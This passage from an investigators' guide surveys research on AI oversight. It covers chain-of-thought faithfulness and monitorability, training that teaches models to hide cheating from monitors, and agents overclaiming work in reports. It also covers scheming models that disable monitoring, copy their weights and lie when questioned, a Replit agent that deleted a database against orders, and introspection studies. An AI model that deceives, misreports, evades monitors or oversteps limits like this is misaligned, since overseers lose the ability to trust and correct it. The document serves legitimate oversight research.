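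These percentages are less exact than they look. Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. One person or program can reasonably count a passing mention as an acknowledgement while another does not.

Chance is another complication. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives a worked example in which a question has four options. Without a hint, the model can only guess, so it picks any given option 25 per cent of the time. With a hint, it follows the hint in 80 per cent of runs and guesses in the rest, so it picks the hinted option in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 85 per cent of runs.

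A researcher sees only the 25 and 85 per cent figures. If the hint never steered the model away from that option, it accounts for at least 60 of the 85 percentage points, or about 71 per cent of the hinted answers. The true share in this example is 80 of the 85, or about 94 per cent. The experiment therefore gives a minimum for the share of hinted answers that the hint caused across all the runs, but it can't identify which answers those were.

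### Contradictions without a planted hint

Hints are artificial, so critics could argue that the failures would not occur without them. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for failures on ordinary questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where a model that answers no to both must be wrong about one.

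One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When the researchers asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs. When they reversed the question, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of these, it reasoned that two places on different continents can't meaningfully be south of each other. Neither chain of thought mentioned a preference for "no".

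The researchers counted a model's answers to a pair of questions as unfaithful only if its accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched a wider bias towards yes or no on similar questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on 0.04 per cent (two pairs).

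Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, that the wording of a question affects which facts the model recalls. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they found signs of the bias in the models' internal state before the reasoning began. In either case, each chain of thought can look reasonable by itself. The problem appears only when someone compares it with other runs, and an investigator with one transcript can't make that comparison.

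More recent work suggests that omissions are a wider problem than false reasons. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests explanations of a model's behaviour by changing the circumstances experimentally. In tests on a reasoning model, it found cases where the chain of thought gave no false reasons but left out important parts of the decision, so a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it. Tools for examining the model's internal state gave no improvement over reading the transcript alone.

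### Tasks that require written reasoning

The hint experiments are a limited guide to more serious behaviour. A model can use a hint such as "the answer is A" without working anything out, so it does not need to write about the hint. For sabotage that requires a long plan, a model may need to write out its reasoning.

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, which adapted an earlier Anthropic test with planted clues. METR replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. It kept only problems that the model got wrong in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

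METR then wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. One was an email exchange containing a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, and the answer was the puzzle's solution plus 4. For each clue, METR measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer when it couldn't write any reasoning. If the probability was 1 per cent or less, METR classed the clue as requiring a chain of thought. The three clues METR had copied from Anthropic's test were all trivial by this measure.

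In 21,272 runs with clues that required written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue, and those three may have been labelling errors.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. This reasoning counts as faithful under METR's relaxed standard because the steps are visible. It fails the strict standard, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, and by that standard models were unreliable even on complex clues. The false source hardly matters in a mathematics problem, but it could seriously mislead an investigator who wants to know where an agent got an instruction.

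METR also tested whether another model could detect the use of a clue by reading only the problem, the chain of thought and the answer. The detector caught 99.3 per cent of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2 per cent of those that didn't. It still caught about 99 per cent of the runs that used trivial clues, where strict faithfulness was often low. However, METR had used a rather unnatural prompt because the models often ignored the clues without it, and that prompt may have made them mention the clues more often. METR ran further tests with prompts intended to make the reasoning less revealing, and the results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

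Guan and colleagues make detection the main goal. They define monitorability as the ability of a monitor, usually another language model, to predict a particular property of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it cheated. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the text, so a faithful chain of thought in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French.

The monitor's score is the share of real cases it catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 99 per cent and clears 99 per cent scores 0.98, one that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that flags everything scores 0.

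In some experiments, the researchers changed the prompt and checked whether the monitor could identify the effect. In others, they used problems with few valid solutions and checked whether the monitor could find the one the model had used. They also set impossible coding tasks, where a model that passed the tests must have cheated. A monitor given only the chain of thought did significantly better than one given only the tool calls, their results and the final answer. Monitors given everything generally did best, and longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

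The exceptions fit the argument about necessity. In one group of tasks, essential tools or information were missing, and a model could misbehave simply by claiming to have finished. Guan and colleagues found cases in this group that their monitors couldn't detect, and they note that such a lie probably requires no written reasoning. They cite Emmons and colleagues (2025) for the general point that monitoring is less reliable in these conditions. OpenAI also reported very low monitorability in a test of whether a model's moral judgements shifted to please the user.

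### What the two sides dispute

Both sides accept that chains of thought are incomplete and that models often fail to mention simple influences. They disagree about how much this matters.

Researchers disagree about which behaviours need written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the behaviours that pose the most severe risks do, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, but they consider the question open. They also say that some dangerous actions will need little reasoning. For example, an agent with access to an important database can do a lot of damage with one short command.

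When a chain of thought improves a model's performance, some of the benefit may come from the extra computation and not from the steps a person reads. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) responds to the view that on hard tasks the chain of thought is the model's computation in readable form. It cites evidence that meaningless filler, or special "pause" tokens that a model has learned to use, can improve performance on some tasks. Lanham's test with dots found no such benefit, but that model had probably never seen text of this kind in training, so differences in training may well explain the disagreement.

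Researchers also disagree about whether better models will be more transparent. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* raises the possibility that more advanced models may be better at hiding the mismatch between their stated and actual reasoning. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, found that monitorability can improve early in reinforcement learning, but that the improvement depended heavily on the training data and didn't follow from better performance.

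They attribute the improvement mainly to less varied responses and greater attention to the prompt, not to stronger causal reliance on the reasoning. This matters to investigators because a reader may be able to predict an action from text that did little to cause it, so a monitor's high score doesn't establish that the stated reason was the real one. Defenders of monitoring mostly claim that the text helps them detect what a model is doing, which is compatible with the critics' main objection that it doesn't reliably explain why.

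### Training that removes the admission

The case for monitoring assumes that training leaves the model free to write revealing text. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested what happens when training removes that freedom. They used GPT-4o to monitor the chains of thought of a stronger reasoning model as it worked on coding tasks. The stronger model sometimes cheated, and its reasoning often included statements such as "Let's hack". GPT-4o detected the cheating far more effectively with this reasoning than with the actions and outputs alone.

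The researchers then penalised the model during training when the monitor flagged its reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that this didn't stop most of the misbehaviour, and that the model learned to hide its intent. Live Science's *Punishing AI doesn't stop it from lying and cheating* quotes the researchers' warning that a model's "natural monitorability is very fragile".

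A made-up example shows why. Suppose cheating earns 10 points, an honest attempt at a hard task earns 3 on average, and the monitor deducts 8 if the chain of thought states a plan to cheat. Cheating then earns 2 points if the model states its plan, which is less than an honest attempt earns, but it still earns 10 if the model doesn't. Training will therefore favour cheating without stating the plan, if the model can manage it. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because it applies only when the plan is stated. The penalty can stop the cheating only if the model needs to write the plan down to carry it out, or if the developer can detect the cheating itself.

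Developers can accidentally put training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model to give acceptable final answers may also affect its reasoning, since the same parts of the model generate both. Rewards for shorter reasoning may lead the model to leave out steps. If people rate answers after seeing the reasoning, their preferences can influence later training even when the scoring system is never given the reasoning.

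Guan and colleagues tried to measure these effects. When they deliberately rewarded uninformative reasoning, monitorability fell sharply, mostly because the model wrote much less. When they penalised only three topics, they found a small decline in one of 13 evaluations. They also followed two of OpenAI's large training runs without such penalties. Monitorability rose early on and then stayed roughly steady, apart from a noticeable dip midway through one run. They caution against drawing broad conclusions from two runs.

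An investigator should therefore ask how the developer trained the model. If the developer penalised admissions of cheating, a chain of thought that doesn't mention cheating is poor evidence that the agent didn't cheat.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that monitorability had decreased compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. It sometimes succeeded in evading OpenAI's monitors when testers instructed it to.

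OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says it found no evidence of reasoning concealed in seemingly unrelated text. But monitorability also seems to have declined outside those tests. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the release, quotes a system card passage reporting decreases in OpenAI's standard monitorability evaluations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the card's description of the decrease as "substantial".

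Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published a post titled *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Astra has more control over its chain of thought, which makes the limitation OpenAI described in earlier models less reassuring. Investigators also can't assume that results from older models apply to new ones.

Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a separate concern among safety experts about Astra's use of looped Transformers, which run text through the same layers more than once and so allow more calculation before the model writes a token. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until models no longer needed readable reasoning, and not necessarily that Astra itself was harder to monitor. The argument that hard tasks force a model to write out its reasoning depends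 on a limit to how much it can calculate between tokens, and more loops raise that limit.

### Raw reasoning and summaries

Many investigators never see the chain of thought itself. Codex users can read only a summary, and other companies also restrict access. Guan and colleagues excluded the Claude 4 models and Gemini 2.5 and 3 from their comparison because the providers shared only summarised reasoning.

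A summary of a chain of thought can leave out the stated reason for an action, which an investigator needs. Before the coding agent edited the failing test, its chain of thought might have read "The expected value looks out of date, so I will correct it" or "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test to match the program." A summary such as "Updated the expected value in the test" would fit either one.

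With only a summary, the auditor also can't tell what an omission means. If the summary doesn't mention a hidden instruction on a web page, the model may never have written about it, or may have written three paragraphs that the summary left out. A summary can easily lose abandoned plans, doubts and the order in which ideas came up. The auditor also can't cut the reasoning short or insert a mistake to test whether the action depended on it, because that requires the original text.

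Young's keyword search gives some idea of how much a second text can omit. In runs where a hint had influenced the answer, about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) starts from this gap. A keyword search is crude, since reasoning can mention a hint without acknowledging its effect. A final answer also isn't the same as a provider's summary. Still, an auditor who had only the answers would have missed most of the references. The detection rates that METR and OpenAI report also come from tests on full chains of thought, so they may not apply to summaries.

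One safety argument for keeping raw reasoning from the public is that publishing it could push companies to train the reasoning to look safe, which would make it less informative. Korbak and colleagues raise this concern, but they also say that publication would let users notice and report problems, and they make no recommendation either way. Giving investigators private access would probably create less of this pressure. Investigators can still use a summary to decide which parts of the original to request from the provider.

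### Admissions and silence

An admission in a chain of thought is usually much stronger evidence than the absence of one. If an agent writes "I can't fix the program, so I'll change the test" and then changes the test, the text and the action support each other. An agent correcting an outdated test would have little reason to write that sentence.

An admission can still mislead. A model may write down a plan and then drop it, or try it and fail. In two of the sabotage tests by Guan and colleagues, monitors often flagged runs in which the agent tried the harmful task but didn't complete it. The action log can show whether the agent succeeded. An agent may also mention a factor that made no difference, such as a hint to an answer it would have chosen anyway.

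The absence of an admission in the reasoning has many more possible causes. There may have been nothing to admit, the action may have been too simple to need written reasoning, training may have discouraged the admission, or the provider's summary may have left it out. Korbak and colleagues therefore say that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring the chain of thought can catch some misbehaviour but can't by itself provide strong evidence of safety.

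Statistics based on this text have the same limit. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures verbalised metagaming, its term for when a model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section on this measure to emphasise that it counts only what appears in the chain of thought. A low count could mean that the model rarely takes its graders into account, or only that it rarely writes about them.

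The absence of a stated plan is more informative when the agent could hardly have carried out the action without reasoning in writing. Suppose an agent carries out a complicated fraud over 40 steps, and its full chain of thought works through every step as part of an ordinary accounting task. If its developer hasn't trained it to avoid incriminating text, the absence of any fraudulent plan is some evidence that the agent was following misleading instructions.

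By contrast, replacing 107 with 100 in the test takes almost no calculation, so the agent could have taken the shortcut whether or not it wrote about it. Its statement that the value "looks out of date" may be its real reason, but the lack of any admission that it was taking a shortcut adds little support for that. An investigator could learn more by checking whether the test was out of date, or by rerunning the agent with a test that clearly wasn't.

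## Explanations given after the action

In the invented example of the edited test, the developer asked the coding agent about the change the next day, and it replied, "I corrected an outdated test." Asking is quick and produces an answer in plain English, but the model generates that answer when asked rather than retrieving a reason it stored at the time of the edit. The information it can use depends largely on what is still in its prompt.

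### Three ways to ask the same question

If the developer asks for an explanation right after the edit, in the same run and with the chain of thought still in the prompt, the model can repeat its earlier sentence about the value looking out of date. It may also be able to use traces of the calculation behind the edit, because a Transformer generates each new token using results that its layers calculated for earlier tokens. If the model only rereads its reasoning, its answer is no more faithful than that reasoning was.

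In a longer run, the model may no longer have its earlier reasoning when a developer asks it to explain an action. Some systems drop the chain of thought from earlier turns or, like Codex, shorten the whole conversation. The model can still see that it ran the tests, rewrote one and ran them again. If its reasoning was "I can't find the bug, so I'll change the test" and that text is gone, it will usually still give an explanation, but it has to infer a reason from the edit, as the developer could.

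The developer might also paste the log into a new run the next day and ask for an explanation. This new instance didn't do the work, although it will probably still write "I". If the provider updated the model overnight, it is also a different model. Its answer is an interpretation of the log by an instance that may share some of the first agent's tendencies.

The three answers could be identical word for word, so an investigator who wants to use one needs the whole prompt that produced it, not just the question and the reply.

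### A wrong account of an easy sum

Restoring the full prompt doesn't guarantee a true explanation. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers could compare a model's account of a calculation with the calculation itself. They used circuit tracing to search Claude 3.5 Haiku for features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

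One task was 36 + 59. The researchers found that the model used two paths in parallel. One estimated the total, and the other worked out its last digit. Since 6 + 9 ends in 5, a total in the nineties must be 95. But when they asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the method children learn at school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic within its layers without such explanations to guide it. On this view, explaining a sum and doing one are separate skills, and training never required the model's explanation to match its calculation.

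The schoolbook method is a good justification of the answer, but it isn't how the model got there. The same could be true of the agent's reply about the edited test.

The researchers' method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and some of what it finds may be a product of the method. In 2025, understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work. Investigators can't yet check an agent's explanation of a long run this way.

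### Reports of work that did not happen

Agents also describe what they did, usually in a closing report, and investigators can check these descriptions against the log. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service, and asked them to report how they had scoped the review. The files were short enough for each model to read them all. The study counted a file as read if even one line unique to that file had reached the model.

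Even by that lenient measure, the agent left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs. It claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs, didn't mention the gap in 213, and admitted the gap in 152. The share of incomplete runs with a misleading report, meaning a false claim or an undisclosed gap, ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6 Luna.

These reports could cause harm. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, while agents that had read at least part of every file missed 32.4 per cent. In a second experiment, agents required to delegate parts of the review to other agents covered more files, but they still gave misleading reports in at least 83 per cent of the runs that remained incomplete.

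The researchers used only five tasks and made them demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports from real sessions with developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37 per cent).

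In a separate set of 339 faulty claims, 69 per cent overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the request it was meant to update hadn't changed. Another 12 per cent were faulty technical explanations. In one, a helper agent suggested that an audio component might be failing to carry sound, and the final report presented this as the established cause of the silence.

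In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce, a research organisation, tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had no tool for running code but repeatedly claimed to have run some, in one case on a laptop outside ChatGPT. When a user requested a large prime number, o3 gave a number that wasn't prime and claimed to have tested it. After the user pointed out the error, it said it had copied the number incorrectly. Transluce suggested that this might have happened because the model could no longer read its chain of thought from earlier turns, so it had to answer questions about reasoning that was missing from its prompt.

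According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims to training that rewarded attempts for looking successful. OpenAI then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6 per cent of their incomplete file reviews still had misleading reports. This suggests that any improvement didn't extend far beyond impossible tasks. The file reviews were long but feasible, so the result doesn't show that the new training failed on impossible tasks.

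An agent can also give a false report of what can be done after an accident. In July 2025 an agent on Replit, a platform for building software, deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. By Lemkin's account, the agent told him that the platform's rollback function couldn't restore the data, but the function worked when he tried it. The agent also told him that it had panicked. The deletion was documented and Lemkin could test the claim about recovery, but he had no way to confirm that the agent had panicked.

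An agent may overstate its results even to someone using it for a crime. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a hacking group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state, had used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Claude often exaggerated its findings to the hackers, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully automated attacks. An investigator who found only Claude's reports to the hackers could easily overestimate what the group had stolen.

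### Questions to a model with something to hide

Smyth and colleagues gave their agents no reason to conceal anything. Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, deliberately gave models such a reason in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024). In a typical scenario, a model received a goal and then found files showing that its developers wanted something else. Some models switched off a monitoring program or tried to copy what appeared to be their own parameters to another server. The researchers then questioned these models in the same conversation.

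After scheming, OpenAI's o1 kept up the deception in more than 85 per cent of its answers to follow-up questions. Its earlier actions were still in the prompt, so missing information can't explain the false answers. o1 is an old model, so this figure shouldn't be applied to current ones. But in later work, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, which was to exploit the biases of the models that scored it. This version was similarly reluctant to reveal its goal when asked directly, although Anthropic found internal features that corresponded to the goal.

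### Can a model observe its own workings?

To explain its motive honestly, a model also needs some access to what produced its action. Researchers call this ability introspection, and they disagree about whether any model has it.

In one early test, Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, such as the second letter of their reply to a certain prompt, and compared them with other models that had the same information about that behaviour (*Looking Inward*, 2024). A model predicted itself better than another model did, according to the summary in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026).

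This advantage has other possible explanations. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or built-in tendencies, which could make one better at predicting itself without any introspection. A model might also simulate its reply by running much the same calculation in advance. That would help predict what it will do, but it wouldn't reveal why.

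In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researcher Lindsey (2026) set stricter criteria for a model's description of its internal state. The description must be accurate, and it must depend on that state, so that a different state would lead to a different description. The model must not infer the description from its own earlier output, and it must register the state in some way before putting it into words. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence on the last criterion.

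His main method was to change a model's internal state and see whether the model could report the change:

1. He recorded the model's internal activity in response to "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "dust".
2. He subtracted the average activity for other words, which left a pattern specific to "dust".
3. In a new conversation, he explained to the model that researchers might inject a thought into its processing.
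4. He added the "dust" pattern to its internal activity and asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It had to report the detection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have learned of the injection by reading its own answer. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. Lindsey also found that the injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions.

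The model's answers often included vivid details, for example that the thought felt artificially placed. Lindsey cautions that these details may be invented even when the detection is real.

The wording of the question also affected the answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, uses a prompt stating that half the trials will contain an injected thought. When Lindsey left out any such explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept. An investigator's situation is usually closer to the second case, because nobody knows in advance what the model should look for.

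Another of Lindsey's experiments tested claims about intention. He inserted the word "bread" into a conversation as though the model had written it, in a place where it made no sense. When he asked about the word, the model called it an accident. When he repeated the test but also injected the "bread" pattern into the model's earlier internal activity, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier internal activity, which is evidence that the model had some access to that activity. But its claim to have meant the word was false, because Lindsey had inserted it.

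Singh and colleagues doubt that a model has to monitor itself to detect an injection. An injected concept makes the model's state unusual, so a model could pass the test by reacting to anything odd. They added trials in which the prompt, rather than an injection, pushed a model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported these as injections, even after being told how the two differed. The researchers couldn't run the test on Lindsey's Claude models because outsiders don't have access to their internal activity.

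In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) tested how hard it is to detect a change in a model's internal activity. They gave an open model nine sentences, altered its internal activity during one of them, and asked it which one. The model was right 89.6 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent by chance. But a probe, a very simple program trained to read the model's internal activity, was right 99.1 per cent of the time. The change had left an obvious trace, so a correct answer didn't require any general ability to inspect a calculation. When the researchers made the change at a different layer, the model's score fell to 37.7 per cent.

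*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) is more positive. It introduces a set of introspection tests and concludes that leading models have some access to their own tendencies that outsiders lack, although success on one task doesn't necessarily carry over to another. Even if that is right, these experiments mostly test whether models can predict their own behaviour or identify changes that the researchers made. To explain why it deleted a folder, an agent would need access to several causes at once and to how much each contributed, which is much harder than naming an injected word.

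### What people know about their own reasons

People are also unreliable about the causes of their own behaviour. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone rejected the idea when they suggested it.

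Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their own behaviour by applying common beliefs about what causes that kind of behaviour. They found that observers given only a description of a situation tended to give the same explanations as the people who had been in it. The addition example fits this account quite well, since the model gave the explanation a person would expect.

The comparison doesn't extend to reports of the actions themselves. The shoppers knew which pair of stockings they had chosen, even though they were wrong about why, whereas the agents in the file reviews were often wrong about whether they had opened a file. A person also remembers some of the act when interviewed, but software can remove a model's reasoning before the question is asked, or send the question to an instance that didn't take the action. The shoppers also hadn't been through training that scored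 their reports, and such training is one suspected cause of o3's false claims.

### Why investigators should still ask

An agent's explanation of what it did can point investigators to evidence even when the explanation is not reliable evidence itself. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, a developer reported that some database tables were missing. The agent added code to create them and assured the developer that they would now exist, but the same errors came back. When the developer challenged it, the agent reexamined its code and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment. This explanation came from rereading the code, and anyone could check it the same way, so it was useful whether or not the agent knew why it had made the mistake.

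Admissions of incomplete or failed work also seem more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents, and compared their final reports with the records. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the result makes sense if training tends to reward the appearance of success, because an admission goes against that pressure.

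The 339 faulty claims from Yang and colleagues don't show how often agents admit their mistakes, because the researchers selected cases in which the agent had conceded the error. Admissions can also be false. Models tend to agree with views a user has expressed, so a question such as "Did you change the test because you couldn't find the bug?" may produce a yes even if the true answer is no. "What did you change, and what did you check first?" is a safer question, and its answer is easier to compare with the log.

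Developers are also trying to train models to give more honest reports. In OpenAI's work on "confessions", a model gives its normal answer and then writes a separate report on its own conduct. *Split Personality Training* (2026) explains that the reward for an honest confession is independent of the reward for the task. Admitting to cheating therefore doesn't reduce the model's task reward, but falsely denying it reduces the confession reward.

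OpenAI's method reportedly achieved a low rate of false negatives, where a model misbehaved and didn't confess. An investigator would also need the rate of false positives, where a model confessed to something that didn't happen, because a model that confessed to everything would have no false negatives. Training can only reward honesty where developers can tell whether a confession is true. They can check "I edited the test" much more easily than "I edited it because the value looked out of date".

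There is some evidence that more general training helps. *Split Personality Training* describes another project in which models trained to admit factual mistakes on simple questions became more likely to admit to hidden goals. Anthropic tested honesty techniques on models that generated statements they believed to be false. The best results came from training on general examples that discouraged deception and from prompts that encouraged honesty. Investigators normally can't retrain the model, so prompts are the easier option for them.

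Questioning an agent can also change the evidence, because an agent with working tools may start making repairs. In the cases Yang and colleagues followed, dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 35 tool calls, which could include finishing omitted work or fixing faulty code. Investigators should therefore save the logs and files first, then question a copy of the run that can't write to the originals.

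## Messages between agents

In the invented example, the coding agent sent "All tests pass." to a second agent that publishes finished programs. The channel's stored copy of that message has an advantage over the explanation the coding agent gave the next day, because it dates from before anyone asked questions and nothing the agent writes later will change it. But its value as evidence depends on what an investigator wants to use it for.

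### Five facts about one message

Suppose the two agents communicate through a shared folder. An investigator finds a file there labelled with the sender "coding-agent" and the time 16:02, containing the words "All tests pass." The publishing agent released the program at 16:05. The file could serve as evidence of five different facts, but each needs a further record to support it.

| Fact | Further record needed |
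|---|---|
| Someone or something sent the message | The folder software's own record of when it accepted the file |
| The coding agent sent it | The coding agent's harness log, with a tool call that wrote this text at this time |
| The publishing agent read it | The publishing agent's stored prompts, with the text in one of them |
| The publishing agent acted on it | Everything else in its prompt that could have led to the release, and preferably reruns without the message |
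| The content is true | A record of the thing described, here the test results and the version history |

A language model reads a message only if the text is in its prompt. A harness might download a message file and never add it to the prompt, or add only the first 200 characters of a long message. A "delivered" mark therefore shows only that the harness fetched the file. If the prompt was stored, investigators can check it to see exactly what text the model received.

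A message may have made no difference to what an agent did, even if it was in the agent's prompt. For example, the publishing agent's instructions might have told it to release the program at 16:05 unless someone objected. The evidence that a message influenced an action is stronger if the action contains a detail that the agent could only have got from the message, such as an unusual file name. Investigators can also test the connection by rerunning the agent, as a later section explains.

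A false message can explain an agent's action as well as a true one. The real test results are therefore relevant to whether the publishing agent acted reasonably only if the agent could read them at 16:05.

### How a message record can mislead

On many channels, the sender fills in its own name. Any program that can write to a shared folder, for example, can put "coding-agent" in the sender field. Agents can also share a name by accident. If a harness starts ten copies of an agent from one configuration, all ten may be called "coding-agent", and their messages can look like those of a single agent that keeps contradicting itself. If all ten log in with the same password, the channel can't distinguish them either. An investigator can separate them by matching each message to a tool call in one of the ten harness logs.

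Some messages come from scripts. An agent starting a long job might write a small program that posts "Still working, no errors" every ten minutes, and the program may keep posting after the job crashes. The model wrote those words once, before the job began, so they aren't evidence of what it knew when each message was posted. Harnesses also post automatic notices, such as "Task complete" whenever a run ends, even if it ended because of an error. Identical messages at regular intervals, with no matching tool calls, usually come from a script.

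Shorthand can be hard to interpret without its context. If one agent writes "Did 3, same fix as before", an investigator needs the task list to identify item 3 and the earlier messages to identify the fix. The receiving agent may have needed them too. If its harness had shortened the conversation, the earlier fix may no longer have been in its prompt, and it would have had to guess. Even with the full history, a reply of "OK" can mean either "received" or "approved".

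The stored messages may also cover only one of several channels. Two agents working on the same project can communicate through a comment in the code, a file name or a row in a database, none of which the messaging software will record. Agents can also use a channel that their developers never planned, as they did in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which the next section covers. Models may be able to hide meaning in text that looks ordinary to a human reader.

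An empty message store doesn't prove that two agents never communicated. But similar behaviour doesn't prove that they did, because two copies of one model with the same instructions may well arrive at the same plan independently, and two agents that read the same faulty web page may make the same mistake.

### What a digital signature adds

Digital signatures can solve part of the problem with names. The developer gives an agent's harness a private key and a matching public key, which are long numbers. The harness keeps the private key secret and uses it to calculate a signature from the text of each message. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the text, and the check fails if even one character has changed.

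Suppose an investigator finds three signed messages from "reviewer", sent on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, each approving a release. The first two were signed with the same key and the third with a different one. The investigator can conclude that the same key holder signed the first two messages and that nobody has altered them since.

The investigator needs a register, preferably from before the incident, that links each key to an agent, because the signatures don't identify the key holder. Even with a register, any program that can access the private key can sign with it, including a script or another agent that has broken into the machine. The new key on Wednesday might mean that an impostor wrote the message, or that the developer replaced the key on Tuesday night.

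A valid signature also doesn't show that a statement is true. If the coding agent's harness had signed "All tests pass.", the signature would have been no evidence that the program worked. If Monday's signed text says only "Approved", anyone can copy it with its signature and attach it to Wednesday's release, so the signed text should include the release number and the date. Signing each message separately doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted one, but a hash chain, described earlier, can.

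### Plans, announcements and actions

Logs and signatures can help establish who sent which words, but not whether the words matched what the sender planned or did. Researchers have measured this in games, where they can record an agent's private text, its messages and its moves separately.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play six simple economic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan and then announced an action to the others. After reading all the announcements, it chose its real action in private. The researchers could then check whether the agent had departed from its announced action and whether it had written in its plan that it would.

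In one of the games, each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal, and the agents split the bill equally. Each earns 3 points if all order the cheap meal and 2 if all order the expensive one. But an agent always earns more by ordering the expensive meal, whatever the others do. GPT-5.2 acted against its announcement 96.7 per cent of the time in this game, and Llama 4 Maverick 98.4 per cent. In more than 90 per cent of these cases, the agent's private plan already contained a different action from the one it announced.

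The two models behaved in opposite ways, however. The GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal and earned 2 points each. The Llama agents said they would order the expensive meal but nearly always ordered the cheap one, and earned 2.99 points on average. Counting broken announcements makes the two groups look the same, even though only the Llama agents were cooperating.

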